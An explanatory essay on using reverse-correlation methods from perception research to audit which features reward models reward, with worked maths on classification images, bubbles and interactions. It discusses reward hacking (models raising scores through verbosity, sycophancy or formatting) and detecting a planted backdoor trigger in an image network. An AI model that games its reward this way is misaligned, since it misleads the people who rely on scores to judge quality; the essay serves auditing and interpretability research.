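# Psychophysical reverse correlation as a probe of reward model preferences

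## Reward models, and how perception researchers study a judge they cannot question

Reverse correlation is a method from the study of perception. An experimenter varies a stimulus at random, records an observer's judgement of each version, and uses the judgements to infer which parts of the stimulus influenced them. Researchers have used it on single neurons, on listeners trying to hear a tone in noise, and on people looking at faces.

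A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Companies that build language models use reward models in place of human judges, because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. Nobody can ask a reward model for its reasons, so a method that needs only judgements seems well suited to studying one, though how well suited depends on what a score is and what it means for a feature of a response to affect it.

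### What a reward model returns

Training starts with people. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number, and adjust the network until the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

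$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotators' choice. Here that penalty is 0.20 if they chose the higher-scoring response and 1.70 if they chose the other.

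Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, the formula doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A 2.0 on a cooking question and a 2.0 on a legal question may not mean the same thing. The most reliable way to learn what changes the score is therefore to compare several versions of a response to one prompt.

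The score also comes with no explanation. A response might get 2.0 because it is correct, or because it is long and confident despite being wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a lossy compression of what people value, in which many different behaviours map to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive identical scores. The common kind of reward model gives one score for the whole response, though some models for reasoning problems give one at every token (a word or piece of a word).

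### Why it matters what earns the score

The next stage of training changes a language model in whatever way makes its responses score higher. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model raises its score through features that do not make its responses better.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They start from a true reward, a proxy for it, and a set of policies (ways of behaving). The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2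 to 1.

This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy passes only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any reward model is therefore hackable in this sense, and an auditor learns little from the label alone. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures reward hacking against a base policy. In its traffic example, a policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking because it earns less true reward than typical human driving.

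An auditor mostly wants a list of the features that a particular reward model overvalues, which is more concrete than either definition. Wang and colleagues name verbosity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), inflated politeness and formatting tricks as the usual candidates. The hard part is showing that a given reward model responds to one of them.

### Going with a high score and causing one

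Suppose a reward model scores many film reviews, and those starting with a vowel score lower. Does the model penalise opening vowels?

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, built this trap on purpose. They put typos into film reviews, but only into reviews that began with a vowel, and had an open reward model score the lot. Let $W = 1$ mark a review that starts with a vowel and $R$ its score. The obvious comparison is

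$$E[R \mid W = 1] - E[R \mid W = 0]$$

The estimated effect of starting with a vowel was negative, and it grew more negative as typos were added. One misspelt review scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When the language model rewrote it again to restore the initial vowel, keeping the spelling correct, the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-point rise came from the spelling and not the vowel.

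The quantity that captures this is the average treatment effect, the mean change in score when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed:

$$E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

$Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of the same response to prompt $X$, with and without the attribute. The estimated effect of opening with a vowel stayed close to zero no matter how many typos Reber and colleagues added.

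The difference in averages is a good way to guess which reviews in that pile score well, but it doesn't reliably predict what a language model will pick up in training, because avoiding opening vowels would not raise the model's reward. The causal effect is more useful for understanding reward hacking.

Randomisation is the standard remedy. If a coin flip decides which reviews get typos, the typos can line up with opening vowels only by chance, and the difference in averages estimates the causal effect of typos. Reverse correlation randomises many parts of a stimulus at once. The estimate reflects everything the experimenter changed, which may be more than they intended, especially with text. Deleting a flattering phrase, for example, may also leave a broken sentence.

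### From neurons to listeners

Reverse correlation entered neuroscience through de Boer and Kuyper's 1968 work on hearing. Researchers play random noise to an auditory neuron, which fires now and then, and average the stretches of noise that came just before each spike. Features of the noise unrelated to the firing average out, leaving the spike-triggered average, which shows the kind of input that makes the neuron fire.

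Ringach and Shapley (2004) explain in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* that the method is named for working backward from the response to the stimulus, whereas an ordinary correlation works forward from the stimulus. Both give the same sum, but working backward takes less computation because spikes are rare and moments without a spike add nothing to the total. In 1975 Erich Sutter computed the sum for a neuron in a cat's visual cortex with tape recorders and a camera. Each spike triggered an exposure, so the images accumulated on the film.

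Ringach and Shapley also say that the method works for cells that the stimulus drives but fails for cells whose firing depends on memory or decisions. A reward model with fixed weights meets that condition rather well, because it carries nothing over from one response to the next. But we should not expect a large network to be linear.

Work on human listeners began at about the same time. In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) describes how a graduate student's advisers suggested in 1965 that the student tape an experiment in which people listened for a tone in noise. The student could then search the noise for whatever had influenced the listeners' answers. The first attempt failed because the tones were too faint to find on the tape. Narrower noise helped, as did playing the same tape repeatedly and averaging the listener's ratings.

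By 1971 Ahumada and Lovell were generating the noise by computer, so they knew the energy at each frequency on every trial and could regress the average ratings on it. Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), in their paper on *FastACI*, a software toolbox for such experiments, date the first use of reverse correlation in hearing research to this work. Listeners gave the most weight to the frequency of the tone and negative weight to the frequencies on either side, so energy at those neighbouring frequencies made them less likely to report a tone. The weights also differed between trials with a tone and trials without one, which the method's simplest model of an observer, a single linear filter, cannot explain.

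Ahumada applied the approach to vision in 1996. The task was to judge whether the right of two short lines was level with the left one or one pixel higher. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would ignore it. Ahumada served as the observer for 1,600 trials. He then averaged the random noise according to his answers to produce a map of weights, called a classification image. It showed weight on both sides because he had been comparing the two lines.

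### An ambiguous word, 250 times

*Mmm whatcha say?* (Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) is a small example of the whole procedure. It examines how the pitch and speed of a sentence affect which word people hear at the end. The researchers first made a sound halfway between "pill" and "peel", using a speech recogniser to find the point where the two were about equally likely, and placed it after "I heard them say". A French version used "pull" and "poule".

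Each listener heard the phrase 250 times. The researchers divided it into 13 windows of a tenth of a second and, on every trial, randomly shifted the pitch of each window, typically by about a semitone, and randomly stretched or compressed its duration. The listener then said which of two words they had heard. The researchers averaged the pitch and timing changes that led to each answer and compared the two averages. This gave 26 weights per listener, 13 for pitch and 13 for speed, from roughly twelve minutes of listening.

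The result for speed was clear in both languages. Slow speech early in the phrase and fast speech just before the target word both pushed listeners towards the word with the faster vowel. The effect of speed changed sign about 200 to 300 milliseconds before the target. The researchers did not have to guess that moment in advance, as they would have in an experiment that tested one cue at a time. Native and non-native speakers produced very similar profiles.

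The pitch results were weaker and less consistent, and in English they partly contradicted the prediction. Some listeners also favoured one answer whatever they heard. French speakers, for example, chose "poule" 70% of the time when the word was played alone. Tuttösi and colleagues attribute some of this to their design, which played one sound per trial instead of two to compare.

### A reward model as the observer

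The transfer to reward models is easy to write down.

| | Speech study | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | a listener | the reward model |
| Stimulus | a phrase with an ambiguous word | a prompt and a response |
| Random variation | pitch and speed of each window | changes to parts or attributes of the response |
| Judgement | "pill" or "peel" | the score |
| Result | a weight for each window | a weight for each part or attribute |

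One advantage of a reward model as an experimental subject is that its score is a real number. A listener's choice between two words carries at most one bit, while a score can register changes too small to alter that choice. Ahumada's early experiments used averages of repeated ratings to get a similar measure from people.

A standard reward model also has no random step when it scores a response, so it gives the same response the same score each time, apart from rounding differences between machines. Ahumada notes that human observers classify the same image differently on different occasions, and models this as a decision threshold that varies from trial to trial. If this variation is as large as the effect of the noise in the stimulus, the expected classification image shrinks to about 71% of the size it would have with a fixed threshold. Repeating a trial with a reward model adds no information,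 so the whole budget can go to new trials. The estimates are still noisy because every part of the response varies at once, and the effects of the other parts blur the estimate for any one of them.

Osses and colleagues report that auditory experiments have often needed thousands of trials, which can tire participants. A reward model can score thousands of responses without getting tired or changing its criterion partway through.

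The last difference weakens the case for reverse correlation. Anyone who has a reward model's weights can usually compute its gradients, the rates at which the score changes with small changes to the input. Researchers can't do this with a listener. Random trials can still be useful because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word inside the network, while real edits swap or remove whole words. Some reward models are also available only as a service that returns scores. But when gradients are available, researchers still need to justify using reverse correlation.

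As of December 2026, searches have found no published study that applies classification images or bubbles (a form of reverse correlation that hides a stimulus except for randomly placed openings) to a text reward model, though they may have missed work that uses other names. Some of the tools already work with artificial observers, since the toolbox by Osses and colleagues accepts simulated listeners as well as human ones. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) presents a computer-vision method inspired by classification images, but it studied human judgements.

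*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is the closest reward model study to reverse correlation. The researchers gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others) as the response. In one of the smaller models, "LOVE" scored 4.6 and "massacres" scored −9.3. Models with similar training often ranked the tokens quite differently, and common tokens scored higher than they should have. Words for some identity groups scored very low, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content.

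Testing every token avoids sampling error, but it is practical only for one-token responses, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows some 16 billion two-token responses. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues switched to an optimiser that follows the gradients towards scores at the ends of the scale, where the text may look unlike anything a language model would write. Reverse correlation would start from an ordinary response and sample variations of it.

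## Classification images: recovering weights from random noise

What a classification image shows depends on how the observer works. Analyses usually assume a linear observer, who multiplies each part of the stimulus by a fixed weight, adds up the results and says "yes" if the total is high enough. For that observer, the method recovers the template (the set of weights) up to an overall scale, given enough trials. Reward models are almost certainly not linear, so it also matters what the same calculation gives for a nonlinear scorer.

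### The linear observer and four piles of noise

Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint signal is present in a noisy picture. Write $u$ for the signal, which is zero everywhere on trials without one, $z$ for the noise, with one number per pixel, and $w$ for the template. The observer says "yes" when

$$w \cdot (u + z) + e > b$$

The first term is the weighted sum and $b$ is the threshold. The term $e$ is internal noise, which varies from trial to trial. Ahumada puts this variation in the threshold instead, with the same result. To keep the formulas short, let the noise in each pixel be Gaussian with variance 1, let the squared weights add up to 1, and let $\gamma^2$ be the variance of $e$.

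The experimenter sorts the trials into four groups. When the signal was present, a "yes" is a hit and a "no" is a miss. When it was absent, a "yes" is a false alarm and a "no" is a correct rejection. The experimenter then averages the noise in each group, leaving out the signal.

Ahumada proves that the expected value of each of these four averages is a multiple of the template. The argument is short. Split every noise picture into a part that lies along $w$ and a remainder. The answer depends only on the part along $w$. In Gaussian noise with the same variance in every pixel, the remainder is independent of that part, so it averages to zero in every pile. Only a multiple of $w$ is left. For trials with the same signal, of which a fraction $p$ got a "yes", the multiple is

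$$E[z \mid \text{yes}] = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p\,\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}\; w$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative version. For the "no" trials, replace $p$ with $1-p$ and reverse the sign. Internal noise appears only in the square root, so it makes the image fainter without changing its pattern. For a standard reward model the square root is 1.

The formula also explains why errors gave clearer images than correct answers in Ahumada's first visual experiment. If an observer with no internal noise gives 100 false alarms in 1,000 trials without a signal, the average noise is about 1.75 times the template on the false alarms and about −0.19 times the template on the 900 correct rejections. The average over the correct rejections has a third of the sampling error, but the template in it is only a ninth as strong, so the 100 errors give an image three times as clear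 as the 900 correct answers.

To get one image, subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average for each stimulus and add the two differences:

$$\hat{w} = (\bar{z}_{\text{false alarm}} - \bar{z}_{\text{correct rejection}}) + (\bar{z}_{\text{hit}} - \bar{z}_{\text{miss}})$$

Ahumada first chose this rule arbitrarily and later showed that it is close to the best one when both stimuli are equally common and produce the same number of errors. Otherwise, the more common stimulus should get more weight, as should the one with more errors. If the observer gets 10% of one kind wrong and 30% of the other, the difference for the second should get about twice the weight. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler worked out optimal weighted sums in 2002, and Murray's 2011 review, *Classification images*, lists them among the field's key developments.

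### The same problem as a regression

The linear observer is already a regression model. If internal noise is Gaussian, the chance of a "yes" to a particular picture is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot (u+z) - b}{\gamma}\right)$$

This is a generalized linear model, meaning a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. Knoblauch and Maloney proposed fitting it directly by finding the weights that make the observer's answers most probable. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, a study of speech perception, gives two reasons to prefer direct fitting to averaging. An experimenter can build in the expectation that neighbouring weights are similar, which considerably reduces the number of trials needed. The noise also doesn't have to be Gaussian, which matters for text because a word is either present or absent.

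The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form, with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$. So auditors who could see only which of two responses a company's reward model preferred could vary both responses at random and fit a logistic regression to the choices. But if the reward model is linear and has no internal noise, some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, and the fitted weights grow without limit. Auditors would then have to limit the size of the weights and interpret only their relative sizes.

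When the score itself is available, ordinary linear regression of the score on the random changes is enough to estimate the weights. The result has a useful interpretation even when the scorer isn't linear.

### When the observer returns a number

Let $f(z)$ be the score of a stimulus after the experimenter adds noise $z$, with variance $s^2$ in each component, and let $\bar{f}$ be the mean score. The estimate is

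$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{s^2}\, E\big[(f(z) - \bar{f})\, z\big]$$

The classification image is the average, over all trials, of each trial's noise multiplied by how far that trial's score was above or below the mean. Trials with above-average scores add their noise to the image, and trials with below-average scores subtract it. Subtracting the mean score doesn't change the expected result, because the noise averages to zero, but it makes the estimate much less variable when all the scores are far from zero, say near 12.

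For Gaussian noise this quantity equals the gradient of the score averaged over the noise:

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\, E\big[(f(z) - \bar{f})\, z\big] = E\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

Statisticians know this as Stein's lemma. With a single input it takes one line. The Gaussian density $p(z)$ has slope $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)/s^2$, so integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\int z\, f(z)\, p(z)\, dz = -\int f(z)\, p'(z)\, dz = \int f'(z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

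*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses the lemma to connect two ways of explaining a network's output. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients at many noisy copies of an input, while a version of LIME fits a linear function to the network's outputs on noisy copies. With the same Gaussian noise and enough samples, both converge to the formula above. A classification image for a real-valued score is therefore also the best linear approximation to the scorer in the region the noise covers.

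If the scorer is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and the estimate is the template. If the scorer computes one weighted sum and then applies a curve $h$, so that $f(z) = h(w \cdot z)$, the estimate is $w$ times the average slope of $h$. The proportions of the weights are therefore correct for any curve whose average slope isn't zero. Squashing a reward model's scores into a narrow range would not by itself distort them.

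For any other scorer, the estimate depends on how much noise the experimenter used. For example, a scorer might add one point when $z$ exceeds 1 and otherwise not depend on $z$. Its gradient at the starting point, $z = 0$, is zero, so an auditor who checked only that gradient would conclude that the input has no effect. The estimate is about 0.24 with noise of standard deviation 1, but about 0.0005 with standard deviation 0.25, because $z$ then exceeds 1 in almost no trials. *GLIME* (2023), a paper on methods that explain single predictions, covers the limit in which the noise shrinks to zero and the estimate approaches the ordinary gradient.

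More noise also makes the estimated weights more stable. Agarwal and colleagues show that the estimates for two nearby inputs can differ by at most the distance between the inputs times $M/(2s)$, where $M$ bounds the size of the gradient. Doubling the noise halves this limit. But the estimate then describes a wider neighbourhood, which may include stimuli of no interest. An auditor should probably report the amount of noise along with the weights and try more than one noise level.

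By the lemma, random trials with Gaussian noise estimate the same quantity as averaging the model's gradients over that noise. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, averaging the gradients required fewer samples. An auditor with access to a reward model's weights therefore has little reason to estimate an average gradient from scores alone, and can keep random trials for edits such as deleting a word.

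### Two scorers, four trials each

Two small examples show what the average can and can't detect. Both use two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each either +1 or −1, so four trials cover every combination.

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Score if $f = 2z_1 - z_2$ | Score if $f = z_1 z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both scorers have a mean of zero and the inputs have a variance of 1, so the estimate is the average of input times score. For $2z_1 - z_2$, this recovers the weights exactly. The products with $z_1$ are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which average 2, and the products with $z_2$ are 1, −3, −3 and 1, which average −1.

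For the score $z_1 z_2$, the products with $z_1$ are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and those with $z_2$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both average 0, even though changing either input always moves the score by two points. The direction of that change depends on the other input, so the effects cancel.

A reward model could easily behave somewhat like this. Suppose $z_1$ records whether a response opens with an apology and $z_2$ whether it refuses the request. A model might reward an apology when it comes with a refusal and penalise it when it comes with an ordinary answer. If half the trials are refusals, the average effect of apologising could be close to zero. An auditor who saw only the classification image would wrongly conclude that apologies don't affect the score.

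The remedy is to treat pairs of inputs as inputs in their own right. Multiply each score by $z_1 z_2$ and average, and the four products are all 1, so the pair gets a weight of 1. With Gaussian noise the general version is

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{s^4}\, E\big[(f(z) - \bar{f})\, z_i z_j\big]$$

which, by using Stein's lemma twice, equals the average of the score's second derivative with respect to inputs $i$ and $j$. The table of these numbers is a second-order kernel (some definitions include a factor of one half). Its off-diagonal entries measure interactions, cases in which the effect of one part depends on another. Its diagonal entries measure curvature, as when some of a feature helps and too much hurts. Inputs that are only ever +1 or −1 can't reveal curvature, since each takes just two values.

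The kernel gets large quickly. A response with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs, and one with 200 parts has 19,900. Neuroscientists often summarise such a table by its eigenvectors, the few directions along which it has the most effect. For $z_1 z_2$ these are the sum and the difference of the inputs, because

$$z_1 z_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1+z_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1-z_2)^2$$

The score is higher when the two inputs agree and lower when they disagree. Spike-triggered covariance applies the same idea to neurons by comparing the spread of the noise that preceded spikes with the spread of all the noise. It works on some cells for which simple averaging fails. For example, some cells in the visual cortex fire equally for a pattern and its negative, so the average stimulus before a spike is blank.

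Interactions can also involve more than two inputs, and a score of $z_1 z_2 z_3$ gives zero weight to every single input and every pair. If the scorer has no internal noise, we can measure how much the single-input weights miss by fitting them on some trials and checking how much of the variation in scores they predict on new ones. They account for all of the variation when the score is $2z_1 - z_2$ and none when it is $z_1 z_2$. A human listener's internal noise could also cause poor predictions, but a reward model has none, so with enough trials to estimate the weights precisely, any variation they fail to predict must come from interactions or curvature.

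### Features that can turn up anywhere

A classification image assigns a weight to each location. This works well if the observer always looks for the same thing in the same place, but less well if the observer would respond to it anywhere.

Suppose an observer looks along a row of pixels for a bright one with a dark one to its right. Each pixel can be the bright half of one such pair or the dark half of another. If pairs at every location determine the answer equally often, the positive and negative weights cancel everywhere except at the two ends of the row, and the image is almost blank even though the observer is looking for a specific pattern. In milder cases the image is only blurred, as Ahumada suspected of his image from the task with two short lines.

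This problem is common in text. Suppose a reward model gives a one-point bonus if a flattering phrase appears anywhere in a ten-sentence response, but no more for repeats. On each trial, the experimenter flips a coin for every sentence to decide whether it gets the phrase. The phrase in sentence four affects the score only if the other nine sentences lack it, which happens on average once in 512 trials. Its estimated effect is therefore about 0.002 points, even though adding it to a response without flattery raises the score by a full point. Sparse changes help a good deal. If each sentence has only a 10% chance of getting the phrase, the estimate rises to 0.39 points.

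To deal with uncertainty about location in vision, Tjan and Nandy use a "clamped signal", which *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes. They analyse the noise that lay over the target on trials where the observer answered wrongly. Because the target is at a known place, the noise there is the most likely reason for the mistake, and the template shows up there without the smearing. The approach worked well in several tasks with two possible answers. A rough equivalent for text would be to start from a response that contains the phrase exactly once and randomly remove it. The estimated effect would then be the full point. However, the auditor would already have to suspect the phrase, which gives up some of the appeal of random variation.

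### Features that go together

So far each part of the stimulus has varied independently of the others. In natural stimuli the parts tend to be correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar brightness, and long responses have more headings and lists than short ones.

If the stimuli are Gaussian, correlation alone is easy to correct. Suppose a score equals $z_1$, and $z_2$ has no effect on the score but correlates with $z_1$ at 0.8. Simple averaging gives weights of 1 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which holds the correlations among the inputs, gives the correct weights of 1 and 0. Linear regression makes this correction automatically. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* adds it to the four-pile formula by multiplying each noise picture by the inverse matrix before averaging.

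The correction can fail when the stimuli are not Gaussian and the scorer is not linear. In a made-up example, two responses are short, two are medium and two are long, and only one of the six, a long one, has bullet points. The reward model gives long responses one point and the others zero, regardless of bullets. A linear regression of the score on length (0, 1 or 2) and bullets (0 or 1) gives length a weight of 0.43 and bullets a weight of 0.29. A straight line for length can't fit the jump in score between medium and long, and because bullets occur only in a long response, their weight makes up some of the difference. More responses in the same proportions would give the same wrong weights. If the experimenter instead added bullets at random to responses of every length, the expected weight for bullets would be zero.

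Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They simulated a neuron that fires when a 30-by-30-pixel patch of a photograph matches its filter well enough. They computed the exact average patch before a spike, as if from unlimited data, and then applied the standard correction. The result had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correction worked when they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same pairwise correlations. It also works for any stimuli if the response is linear, so the failure requires both non-Gaussian stimuli and a nonlinear response.

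Their alternative is to look for maximally informative dimensions. A candidate template $v$ turns each stimulus into one number, $x = v \cdot g$, where $g$ is the stimulus. The analyst compares how these numbers are distributed over all stimuli with how they are distributed over the stimuli that led to a spike, and computes

$$I(v) = \int P_v(x \mid \text{spike}) \log_2 \frac{P_v(x \mid \text{spike})}{P_v(x)}\, dx$$

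This is the information, in bits, that the number carries about a spike. A search then adjusts $v$ to maximize this information. The method does not assume Gaussian stimuli or a linear response. From about 50,000 spikes, the search recovered the simulated filter with an overlap of 0.92.

Sharpee and colleagues also simulated an auditory neuron and played it recorded speech, in English and then in Russian. The ordinary averages differed between the languages even though the neuron was the same, but the most informative templates were nearly identical. An auditor who estimated a reward model's weights from two collections of natural responses could likewise mistake a difference between the collections for a difference in what the model rewards.

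A feature can predict responses well merely because it is correlated with the features that drive them. In these simulations, even a randomly chosen direction had a high probability of carrying about 60% of the information for a neuron with two filters, because natural scenes are so correlated. Finding the right pair of directions required searching over both at once, and Sharpee and colleagues expected their algorithm to be most useful for about ten or fewer directions. Randomising the features independently, where an experimenter can do so, seems much easier, but independent noise may not resemble anything the observer normally encounters.

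### White noise and image networks

Researchers have tried this on neural networks that classify images, with mixed results. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then showed it a million images of random noise and averaged the images it assigned to each class. The averages for 0 to 7 looked recognisably like those digits. The network put most of the noise in class 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its shape with other digits.

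Borji and Lin tested how much information the averages contained by using them as templates, labeling each test digit by its best match among the ten. This got 25.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages therefore contained some information about the digits, but a linear template accounted for only a small part of what the network could do.

Logistic regression is perhaps the more telling test, because it is a linear classifier whose true weights can be inspected. It classified 92.5% of the digits correctly. Its classification images did not look like digits, but used as templates they got 47.6% right, much better than the network's digit-like images. The classifier's actual weights, used in the same way, got 83.8%, so even in this nearly ideal case a million trials recovered the weights only in part. Borji and Lin took the resemblance between the network's images and digits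 as a hint that convolutional networks extract features much as human vision does, which seems a lot to infer from it.

The method did worse on photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages did not resemble the objects, and they classified only 23.7% of images correctly when used as templates. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because objects in photographs, unlike digits, do not line up from one picture to the next, which is the problem of location again. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best result was 0.18%, against 0.1% for guessing. The network that produced this result assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. Some other networks assigned all one million to one or two classes, and when every trial gets the same answer, there is nothing to compare. The test was not entirely fair, because the noise images were also much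 smaller than the images those networks had learned from.

Borji and Lin tried to make the noise more realistic by building it from patterns found in real images. Template accuracy rose to 35.5% on the digits but fell slightly, to 21.7%, on CIFAR-10. With noise from a briefly trained image generator, only about 100 pictures per experiment were enough to produce a digit-like result. This result should be treated with caution, because if the noise already contains faint digits, averaging the pictures that a network classifies as "3" will tend to produce a 3, whatever features the network used. Such noise also brings back the correlations that caused the failure with photographs.

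Their most encouraging result for an auditor came from networks with a planted flaw. They drew a small x in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those pictures as ones. The trained network did nearly perfectly on clean digits but classified every marked zero as a one. Its classification images showed a strong spot where the x had been, while a map of average gradients showed only a slight one. The method also worked with a mark on the eights and with another on photographs of birds. It didn't require knowing what to look for, but it works best when the mark is always in the same place, as it was here. A trigger phrase that moved around in a response would be harder to find.

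In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) added each of 20,000 noise patterns to a face midway between the average male and average female face, rather than using noise alone. VGG-Face, a face recognition network they had retrained to classify gender, classified 59% of the noisy faces as male, so both categories had plenty of images. Sixteen people judged 1,000 noisy faces each. The network's classification image and the people's had a correlation of 0.73, mostly due to coarse features and hardly at all to fine detail.

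Song and colleagues repeated this with AlexNet, a network originally trained to recognise objects. It classified gender with 89.3% accuracy, but the correlation between its classification image and the human one was −0.04. They also used each classification image as a template on 26,902 photographs of faces. The templates from VGG-Face and from people separated men from women well, by about 1.6 standard deviations, while the template from AlexNet separated them weakly and in the wrong direction. Since AlexNet itself was accurate, its classification image can't be a good account of how it sorts real faces. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that AlexNet relied on completely different information from people. It may do so, or it may use features that no single linear template can describe.

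## Bubbles: showing random parts of a response

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) proposed a form of reverse correlation that hides most of the stimulus instead of adding noise to it. An observer might see a face through a few small openings in a grey screen and be asked whose it is. The openings move at random from trial to trial. If people usually succeed when they can see the eyes and usually fail when they can't, they are probably using the eyes.

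The experimenter adds or removes openings during the session to keep people right about 75% of the time. With too many openings, people would get nearly every trial right, and with too few they could only guess. In either case, we could learn little from their answers about which parts helped.

The analysis is a single division. For each location in the picture, the experimenter adds up the openings that fell there on correct trials and divides by all the openings that fell there:

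$$\text{proportion}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} m(x)}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} m(x)}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mask, which records how much of location $x$ the observer could see on a trial. If the left eye was visible on 200 trials and the observer got 170 of them right, the proportion for the left eye is 0.85. A location that makes no difference to accuracy gets about 0.75, the overall accuracy.

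### Three questions about the same faces

In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) tested 45 students at the University of Glasgow. The students all saw the same 20 pictures, which showed five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. They had all learned the ten names beforehand. A third of the students named the person in each picture, a third judged whether the person was male or female, and a third judged whether the face was expressive.

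A face contains both broad shapes and fine detail, so the researchers split each picture into six layers, from coarse to fine. The coarsest layer stayed visible as a background. Each of the other five was visible only through its own random openings, which were larger in the coarser layers. The students saw the visible parts of all six layers added together. Each student did 1,000 trials, and the researchers analysed the last 500.

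Students needed an average of 33 openings to reach 75% correct when naming people, 20 when judging gender and 15 when judging expression. Part of the gap is probably because a guess is right one time in ten for names and one time in two for gender or expression. Students relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to name people. For gender, the useful fine detail was mostly around the eye on the left side of the picture. For expression, they relied on the mouth and hardly used the eyes.

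Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a computer program that matched each stimulus against stored pictures. The regions that helped the program overlapped only partly with those that helped people. The human maps therefore seem to reflect how people judge faces, not just where the pictures differ.

### The dispute over what the openings measure

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, raised two objections. The first was that nobody had worked out what the division estimates, even for a simple observer. They did so for a linear observer with internal noise who has to tell picture $I_X$ from picture $I_Y$ and favours neither answer. The expected result is

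$$E[B] = u + v \cdot b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

$T$ is the observer's template, $b$ is the shape of one opening, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two pictures location by location, and $*$ blurs one with the other. So the method recovers the template multiplied by the difference between the pictures, then blurred twice.

Where the two pictures are identical, the product is zero and carries no information about the template, whereas a classification image estimates the template there too. Since the experimenter knows $b$, $I_X$ and $I_Y$, they can compute a linear observer's bubbles image from its classification image, but not the reverse. Murray and Gold add that bubbles may appear to need fewer trials only because the double blurring removes so much detail.

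Their second objection was that people may look at fragments differently from how they look at whole pictures. They tested this with four discs at the corners of a square, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square with partly illusory edges. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the observer must say which. In a second version, the wedges all face the same way, so no square appears, though the discs carry the same information.

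In earlier experiments with ordinary noise, three observers used only one disc in the second version, and Murray later found the same in five more. When Murray and Gold ran the task with bubbles, all three of their observers used two or three discs. This is probably because people use another disc when a trial hides the one they would normally look at.

In the noise experiments with the illusory square, observers used whole sides of the figure, including the empty space along the illusory edges. In the bubbles experiment, one of the three observers used a single disc. The bubbles images could not have shown that the empty space mattered, because an opening over a blank area reveals nothing.

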